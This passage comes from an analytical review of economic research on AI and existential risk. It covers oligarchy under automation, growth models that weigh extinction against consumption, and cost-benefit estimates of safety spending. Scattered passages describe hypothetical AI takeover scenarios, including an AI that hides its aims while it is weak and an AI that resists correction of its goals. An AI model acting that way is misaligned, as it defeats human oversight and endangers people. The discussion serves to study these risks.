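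Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would weaken this part of the argument, because no small group of companies could withhold AGI if anyone could build it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that seemed to need far less computing power than its rivals. But Carvalho thinks democratic institutions could break down even if no small group controlled AGI. European elites extended the vote and paid for welfare states partly because unrest threatened their factories. An elite that relied on robots would have less to fear from unrest and no material interest in whether other people were healthy or educated.

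Extreme wealth would also be harder to tax. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. Protest might not help either. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduce it.

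His third concern is that people would lose abilities. The programming system AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants. A student who hears this has less reason to learn to program. If enough students give up, AI's lead over people will grow even if AI doesn't improve, and later students will have fewer skilled people to learn from.

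Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. The communities lost the adults who would have taught and inspired the young, so many members could neither join the new economy nor keep up the old way of life. He fears mass displacement by AI could do similar damage in rich countries.

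The comparison with colonisation makes it credible that a society's loss of skill and confidence can reinforce itself for generations, but it is weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent. Colonisers used deliberate force over a long period, whereas Carvalho's scenario results from small adaptations that nobody plans as a whole. Indigenous peoples have also recovered some of what they lost. Kulveit and colleagues describe many indigenous cultures in North America as more vibrant in some ways than ever, though marginal within modern states.

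In Carvalho's worst case, a tiny elite lives among robots after the rest of humanity has died out or been killed by the elite. He gives no probability for this and does not think it inevitable. His proposed remedies include stricter competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems outside the United States.

### Oligarchs who need customers

In Carvalho's account, the elite doesn't need anyone else because its robots make whatever it wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models owners who still get rich by selling to the public. He assumes that these "oligarchs" hold all the political power and asks whether they would share their income anyway.

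In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Each good has an owner with a modern production method, which is cheaper than the old one but used to require skilled staff. AI replaces all the skilled staff, so the middle class disappears and everyone outside the oligarchy earns the same unskilled wage.

Suppose that this wage is 100, and that each good costs 10 to make by the old method and 5 by the modern one. The owners charge 10, just low enough to keep old-fashioned producers out, and make a profit of 5 per customer. Each person can afford ten goods, so the owner of the twelfth good sells nothing. If the government taxes profits and pays the money out as a basic income, the number of goods a person can afford is

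*n* = *w* / (*p* − *tm*)

where *w* is the wage, *p* the price, *m* the profit on each sale and *t* the tax rate. A tax of one third pays for a basic income of 20, and people can then buy twelve goods. The owner of the twelfth now keeps 3.33 per customer after tax. The owners of the first ten also keep 3.33, but they kept 5 before.

The outcome depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences. If the owner of the twelfth good decides, people get their basic income. If the owners compete by offering money to politicians, the side with more profit at stake wins. Total profit is 50 per person without the tax and 40 with it, so the producers of necessities win and there is no redistribution. Saint-Paul also finds cases in which oligarchs would restrict AI. A luxury producer might restrict it to preserve the middle class if the state could not collect enough tax to replace that class's lost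 income. Producers of necessities might restrict it if they expected popular pressure to force high taxes on them once AI arrived.

So an oligarchy might pay for a basic income out of self-interest, a possibility that Carvalho dismisses. But Saint-Paul assumes an oligarchy from the start and does not model change over time, so his model cannot show that one would form or last. His assumption that unskilled workers still earn a wage is also generous, because robots might eventually take that work too.

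### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Inequality could also contribute to an existential catastrophe without being permanent itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, causes human extinction or irreversible decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

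She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. Surveillance and fake media have destroyed trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too weak and divided to stop.

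In this story, inequality makes society fragile, whereas in Carvalho's and Kulveit's accounts an unequal order might run smoothly for centuries. A well-functioning police state would make collapse less likely but permanent oligarchy more likely.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since those economies recovered. To support the claim of permanence, she would need to explain why survivors could not rebuild.

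### Could people reverse it?

Trammell and Patel argue that "as long as democracy lasts", automation should make redistribution easier. Governments now hesitate to tax high earners heavily because people might work less or start fewer businesses. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear. More of the income at the top would also come from inheritance, which voters tend to regard as less deserved than wages.

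Collecting the tax would be harder, because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. Countries would therefore need to agree on a common tax, and a country that refused might attract so much capital that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

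Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power even when nobody needs their labour, because they could still cause great destruction. A member of Kulveit's team, commenting on the essay, found this unconvincing, arguing that biological weapons threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines, and that a government that feared its population would have a reason to control or shrink it. The commenter also expects AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, to end up owning most capital, in which case taxing rich people would not address the main problem.

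History offers some reassurance. Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty* contrasts the decades after the Second World War with the Gilded Age before the First, when most wealth was inherited and the rich dominated politics. That order looked secure, but it ended. Carvalho likewise credits universal suffrage and the welfare state with preventing the industrial revolution from ending in catastrophe. However, the elites who made those concessions needed workers and soldiers, and AI might remove that need. The oil states are a closer comparison, and they don't all support the pessimists. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

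Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, also objects that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people usually organise when they see a threat to their position. People may even act before the threat is real, just as customers who believe a rumour about a sound bank can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major political conflict before the technology arrives.

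A forecast of permanent inequality is incomplete if it leaves out resistance, but resistance is not guaranteed to reverse the inequality. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. Strikes and mass protests also have the most force while employers and governments still need people. In Korinek's simulation, wages collapse only late in the process, so many workers might see little reason to protest until their bargaining power was almost gone.

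### Permanence as the dividing test

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk imply that inequality in any of these scenarios would be an existential catastrophe if, and only if, it caused the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold.

In a hypothetical 2100, machines do nearly all the work and the richest 0.1% own 70% of the wealth, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Elections still decide who governs, and people still run the courts and the police. A tax on capital pays everyone an income, but the owners have lobbied to keep it low, so many people live in poverty and die early. This severe inequality might last for generations, but a later majority could raise the tax or break up the large inheritances, so it is not an existential catastrophe. If humanity survives for another million years, a century of such inequality would take up 0.01% of that time. That is little comfort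 to the people who live in that century, and the distinction between severe inequality and existential catastrophe will matter less to anyone who gives less weight to future generations.

Suppose the same 0.1% own the same 70%, but also command a robot police force that can stop protests before they begin. AI systems enforce laws that no parliament can change. Legal trusts prevent heirs from spending the family fortune or giving it away, and everyone else lives on an allowance that the owners can withdraw. The two worlds have identical wealth statistics. They differ in who can change the rules, where the state gets its revenue, and whether the people with weapons could refuse an order.

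The second world might meet the condition of permanence. But the owners might still quarrel, as Saint-Paul's oligarchs do over taxes, and one side might seek allies among the poor. A natural disaster might also destroy the machines that kept order. The owners, or the AI systems acting for them, would have to keep control through every such crisis.

Critics who want to rank inequality alongside extinction can cite wage and wealth data to show that inequality is real, but those data describe the kind that governments have reversed before. Permanent inequality depends on transformative AI and on a political breakdown that nobody has yet observed, so it is a conjecture, as AI takeover is, and today's economic data cannot establish it.

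Even a permanent oligarchy might not destroy most of the future's value. In Patel's summary, the essay forecasts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control "all the galaxies". If those descendants filled the galaxies with flourishing people, a totalist might judge that most of the value had survived, despite the extremely unfair distribution. Someone who thinks a good future requires people to govern themselves could reasonably disagree. Most of the value would more clearly be lost if the owners let most of humanity die out and their few heirs never built anything comparable, or if AI systems directed nearly all resources to ends that benefit nobody.

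## Growth models that trade income against extinction

Several economists have tried to estimate how large a chance of AI causing a permanent disaster people would accept in return for its benefits. They add a risk of extinction to models of economic growth and weigh it against extra consumption and, in some models, longer life.

The models start with an assumed risk that AI will kill everyone and calculate what a society with given values should do about it. They do not predict the risk itself. The results are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

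### When to stop using AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should keep using an AI that is both productive and dangerous. While the AI is in use, consumption per person grows at an annual rate *g*, and humanity faces an annual extinction rate *h*. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and humanity's chance of having survived is *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

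Let *u*(*c*) be the yearly welfare of someone who consumes *c*. Using AI for one more year brings an expected loss of *h* × *u*(*c*), because death would take away all of that welfare. It also brings extra consumption of *g* × *c*, and each extra unit is worth *u*′(*c*). Society should continue as long as the loss is no greater than the gain:

*h u*(*c*) ≤ *g c u*′(*c*)

Dividing both sides by *c u*′(*c*) gives Jones's rule:

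*h v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c u*′(*c*))

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because future people would share in both the gain and the loss.

Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and a statistical life is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about 6 times consumption per person, which is about $40,000. An AI that produced 10% growth would pass the test today if its annual risk were below about 1.7%, which is 10% divided by 6. But *v* rises as people get richer, and society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches *g*/*h*.

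### A ceiling on the value of riches

How fast *v* rises depends on utility curvature (γ). Jones uses this function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

He counts death as zero welfare. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so he needs the constant *ū* to make life better than death. The second term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so welfare approaches *ū* but never exceeds it. When γ is exactly 1, log *c* replaces the second term and welfare has no ceiling.

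If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, *v* equals 6 when *ū* is 7, which makes today's welfare 6. Doubling consumption raises welfare to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. However productive AI becomes, higher consumption can therefore raise welfare by at most a sixth, while extinction takes away all of it.

With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, society should continue until *v* reaches 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, roughly the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries, and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, it should stop at once in both cases, because *v* is already 6, above the limit of 5.

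Jones says that he "completely made up" the two risk figures, and his growth rate is five times the US average over the past 150 years. So the results are no guide to whether to use AI, but they show that any confident answer would depend heavily on the assumptions. If γ is 1, doubling the annual risk cuts the best period of use from 40 years to none.

### One gamble, and the effect of longer lives

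Jones's other model treats AI as a single gamble. When society adopts it, everyone dies with a one-time probability δ, and otherwise growth speeds up for good. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

He assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which comes from the ordinary death rate of 1% a year. If γ is 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

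| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If AI also halved the death rate, perhaps by curing cancer and heart disease, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and total welfare for γ = 2 would rise to about 458. Higher income can only raise the value of a year of life from 6 towards 7, but longer lives add whole years worth 6 or more. In Jones's words, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". His formula gives an acceptable risk of about 26% for halving the death rate even if growth stayed at 2%, so lower mortality accounts for nearly all of the 29% risk that is acceptable when growth also rises.

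The case for taking a large risk therefore depends heavily on AI being the only way to get those medical advances. Jones compares adopting AI now with a world where the death rate stays at 1% forever. If ordinary research or a safer AI could halve that rate a few decades later than AI adopted now, the acceptable risk would be much lower.

Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what people value. With the halved death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Jones explains the increase with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept a risk of up to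 50% for that.

These calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two as different, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. Most people who think extinction differs in kind from other harms hold this view, so they have good reason to reject the 29% figure.

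### Four steps to extinction

Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps. Transformative AI arrives within some chosen period with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions in society with probability *p*₂. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. And if its goals are good at first, there is a probability *p*₄ that it is not "corrigible", meaning that it cannot correct them when circumstances change or new facts emerge. The chance of disaster, which they call p(doom), adds up two paths:

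p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Someone who gives every step a probability of 0.5 gets a 12.5% risk from immediate misalignment and 6.25% from later failure, for a total of about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but puts *p*₂ and *p*₃ at 0.3 and *p*₄ at 0.5, gets almost the same total. But the first person sees a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge, while the second sees a 70% chance. Growiec and Prettner invented such combinations to match well-known people's overall estimates, because they knew of no survey that had asked experts about each step.

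The path through *p*₄ allows for extinction long after a takeover that seemed to go well, which Jones's single gamble does not. An AI might expand industry in a way people welcomed, then resist any change of plan when the pollution turned out to be deadly. Its goals might cover most of what people need but omit something like fresh water, and the omission would do no harm until the AI found a way to stop supplying water. Or it might run an economy whose machines no human could operate, and then stop working.

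Growiec and Prettner argue that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human managers, politicians and generals would slow down an economy that otherwise ran at machine speed. They therefore compare growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover to growth of 5–40% with one. The actual choice may be less stark. If AI under human control could produce growth of 10%, a society could have much of the benefit without the risk that comes with a takeover.

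### How much risk, and how much payment

The preferred case in the April 2026 version of Growiec and Prettner's paper has a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover. In this case, a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, would accept a chance of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept it only if it were at least 196 years away. The two thresholds are closely related because, at a 3% discount rate, welfare after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the total.

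The planner would almost never accept an extinction risk that kept rising as people grew richer, and would tolerate little risk of a delayed failure. If the chance of immediate extinction were 0.003%, the planner would require the chance of an uncorrectable flaw that killed everyone after 50 years to be below 1.2%.

These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set welfare to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At a γ of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so even enormous growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. The last column below uses their growth and discount rates, but with a year of life worth 6 years of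 consumption.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after takeover | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 47,000 | 8% |

The ratio of 47,000 is hard to believe, because if a person needs $500 a year to survive, it implies average consumption of more than $23 million a year. Jones's figure at least comes from what people pay to reduce their risk of death, so 16% is a better-supported answer than 0.28% for a planner with a γ of 1.5. Growiec and Prettner could reasonably argue for a figure below 16% on the grounds that a society should fear extinction more than its members fear their own deaths, since births can make up for individual deaths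 but not for the loss of everyone. But for this argument to bring the figure down to 0.28%, a year of life would have to be worth about 70 times what Jones's evidence suggests.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate society's willingness to pay for a guarantee of safe AI, measured as a fixed share of consumption given up every year, forever. They report results only for γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would either avoid AI or give up almost everything. The payment figures are more credible than the 0.28% because at γ = 1 a year of life is worth only 11 years of consumption.

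The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The economy grows by 30% a year, so consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. Without such growth, people would stay poor. The planner would give up 92% of consumption to avoid certain extinction after 100 years.

The planner would pay 25% even with a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of a flaw that kills everyone after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner describe these risks as in line with the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. But their reconstruction of his view gives an AI takeover only a 1% chance even if transformative AI arrives, and the payment calculation assumes a takeover has already happened. The planner is therefore insuring against a total risk of about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's figure.

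Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But willingness to pay is only the most that a guarantee against the risk would be worth, and no such guarantee is available. How much to spend also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk.

### The value of waiting

Jones models AI as a single gamble, taken now or never. He mentions that waiting until the risk can be reduced may be better, but leaves this out of his calculations. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) mainly studies the timing of adoption.

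In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after discovering that chatbots damaged learning.

The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Sectors where the possible damage is small should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as a disaster looks less likely.

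If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only where the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. In sectors with smaller damages, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

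Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use by the amount of harm it does to others, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

Their model is a good argument for caution about harms that people could survive and study, but it fits extinction less well. They count damage as lost output, and their household values every extra dollar equally, which corresponds to a γ of 0. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If many dangers appear only in widespread use, society would learn much less by waiting. An AI might also behave well for decades because it was too weak to do anything else, as in the takeover scenarios in which it hides its aims. A long period without harm would then be weaker evidence of safety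 than the formula implies.

### Whether standing still is safe

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology carries no danger, so the only loss from waiting is slower growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject that assumption because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten humanity. Even a small annual risk would make catastrophe almost certain if the risk lasted long enough. Trammell also co-wrote the essay that forecasts extreme inequality under full automation.

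Suppose one stage of technology carries a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe and lasts 20 years. The yearly risks add up to 4%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 10 years and the total would be 2%. Faster growth shortens a dangerous period, but this helps only if a safer one follows. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable however fast the economy grows.

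Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer societies can afford more safety. They model a planner who can give up some consumption to lower the annual risk:

*h* = *k A*<sup>α</sup> *x*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and *k*, α and β are constants. Early on, people are poor and the planner spends nothing on safety, so *x* stays at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner cuts *x* and the risk falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have used the idea to describe pollution.

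Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never reduces the risk fast enough, and the yearly risks add up without limit. A high γ is thus the reason that growth eventually makes a society safe in this model, whereas in Jones's model it is a reason to refuse a gamble on AI.

According to a forum post titled *Summary*, Thorstad objected that an early version of this theory linked risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 version answers this objection by making risk rise directly with the level of technology. It still depends on a planner who responds sensibly as the danger grows.

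Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a γ of 1.5 and an annual risk that is now about 0.1% and starts to fall after roughly 25 years. In this simulation, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided the jump but carried a one-time extinction risk of just over 1%, the gain would disappear.

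Technology can also be dangerous to develop, whatever its risk once it exists. Jones's rule assumes that doubling the speed of development doubles the annual risk but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good safety policy makes acceleration less likely to raise this kind of risk, but they accept that other plausible models could give the opposite result.

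AI may well be a case where speed adds to the danger, because misaligned goals arise during training and hurried developers have less time to find them. The reassuring results also depend on all technology speeding up together. If AI capabilities advance while the means of controlling AI do not, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which that chance falls to zero.

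In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), takes this as a general case against slowing down, but also quotes their explanation that faster growth raises the risk from developing technology if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper gives a strong reason to doubt that permanent stagnation is safe, but much less reason to oppose temporarily delaying one dangerous technology while research on controlling it continues.

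### One consumer stands for everyone

All four models use a representative consumer, a single imaginary person whose consumption stands for everybody's. This simplifies the mathematics but hides who receives the gains.

In Jones's example with a γ of 2, society accepts a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. In a society of ten people who each consume 1, AI might raise everyone to 1.57, or it might leave nine people at 1 and raise the tenth to 6.7. Average consumption is the same, so the model treats the two outcomes as equally good. But in the second, nine people have run a 4% risk of death with no rise in their consumption. The real outcome may be closer to the second if automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines.

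These models also rarely account for economic harm to workers. Acemoglu and Lensman list mass unemployment among the damages their model could cover, but they measure damage by lost output. If a firm replaced its staff with AI and produced just as much, this measure would show no damage, even though the workers' lost income had gone to the owner.

The main results of all these models weigh extinction or other disasters against growth in average income, and none weighs extinction against a wider gap between rich and poor. The economists know about this limit. Jones points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people for the same growth. Growiec and Prettner write down a welfare function that includes inequality aversion but leave it out of their calculations.

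## What cost-benefit analysis says about spending on extinction risk

The growth models are about whether a society should accept a dangerous AI in return for its benefits. A government that expects companies to build such an AI anyway has to decide how much to spend on making it safer.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a rough precedent, the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans responded to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3% by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so a similar effort might be reasonable.

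Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. More importantly for AI, people had good reason to think that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

### Effectiveness, risk and the value of a life

The average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 is about 6% of income a year, and over ten years about 12%. Like Growiec and Prettner's figures for willingness to pay, these are upper limits.

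Each extra dollar for safety reduces consumption today and slightly lowers the extinction probability (δ). Society should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it saves in expected life. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *L*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. An η of 0.01 is a modest assumption, since raising safety spending by 10% would lower a 1% risk only to 0.999%. Jones calls this value plausible but does not derive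 it from data.

In his full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. He assumes that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that γ is 2, and that future generations get no weight. In this baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

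Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with most of the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%.

Spending nothing is best in his model when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall to 0.3 and the best amount would be zero. Making the spending five times less effective would also bring it below 1.

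### A check in dollars

The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper fails a simple check. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000. It would reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so a cost-benefit test should reject the spending.

The problem is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but he measures spending as a share of a ten-year period. His formula counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy, but only one year of lost consumption. Spending for ten years instead of one buys more safety but also costs ten times as much, so *T* should not appear in the test for zero spending. Removing *T* lowers the baseline product from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is then nothing.

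Correcting the mismatch has the same effect on the baseline model as dividing the risk by ten. The published results therefore apply to much higher risks. Spending 15.8% of GDP is right for a 10% risk of extinction within ten years, and 8.3% is right for a 5% risk. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, but over a century. The mismatch also inflates the average from the simulations.

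The correction does not show that governments should spend nothing, because the effectiveness figure was a guess. In the baseline case, the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $280 billion in the United States, would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk. That seems pessimistic when a few companies build the most dangerous systems and a few billion dollars would pay for a lot of testing.

The simpler three-factor formula gives a more useful figure once the units match. Total spending is then 1.8% of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person. For 330 million Americans, that is $330 billion, or $33 billion a year for ten years. This is far less than 15.8% of GDP but still a large programme. The amount is proportional to η, so someone who thinks spending is a tenth as effective should support $3.3 billion a year.

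### A $400 billion package

Spending on specific measures is easier to judge than spending a given share of GDP. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a list of such measures with the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people, and use Ord's estimates to put the combined chance at 17% over the next century and 1.85% over the next decade. On those figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

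Their measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
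2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, and $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits would be more than five times the cost.

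The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They may well be right, but they assume the spending would be far more effective than Jones does. In his baseline case, $400 billion would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much.

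The package's total cost is also a poor guide to the case for AI spending, because AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of it and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures would be worth paying for even if they prevented only another Covid. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. By Shulman and Thornley's method, the $10 billion for AI safety would pass a cost-benefit test on its own if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody could measure whether a research programme had achieved it.

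Governments spend little on reducing extinction risk, even if such spending is worthwhile. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed why in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A country that makes AI safer protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Companies earn money from more capable systems, but much of the benefit from safety research goes to their rivals and to the public. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, and they cannot vote or buy insurance.

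These are good reasons to expect too little spending, but they do not show how much would be enough. To estimate the right amount, Leigh relies partly on Jones, whose baseline he reports as above 8% of GDP. That figure is the average of Jones's simulations, not the baseline, and it is also affected by the mismatch of years. Leigh's own formula distinguishes extinction from a recoverable disaster by multiplying each year's utility by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards.

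### Counting future generations

The calculations so far mainly count people alive today. In Jones's baseline, adding a single future generation the size of today's population nearly doubles optimal spending. Leigh notes that about 100 billion people have lived and that trillions may follow. If one trillion people will live unless humanity goes extinct, cutting that risk by one percentage point saves 10 billion expected future lives, compared with about 82 million among people now alive. Some philosophers conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty or inequality.

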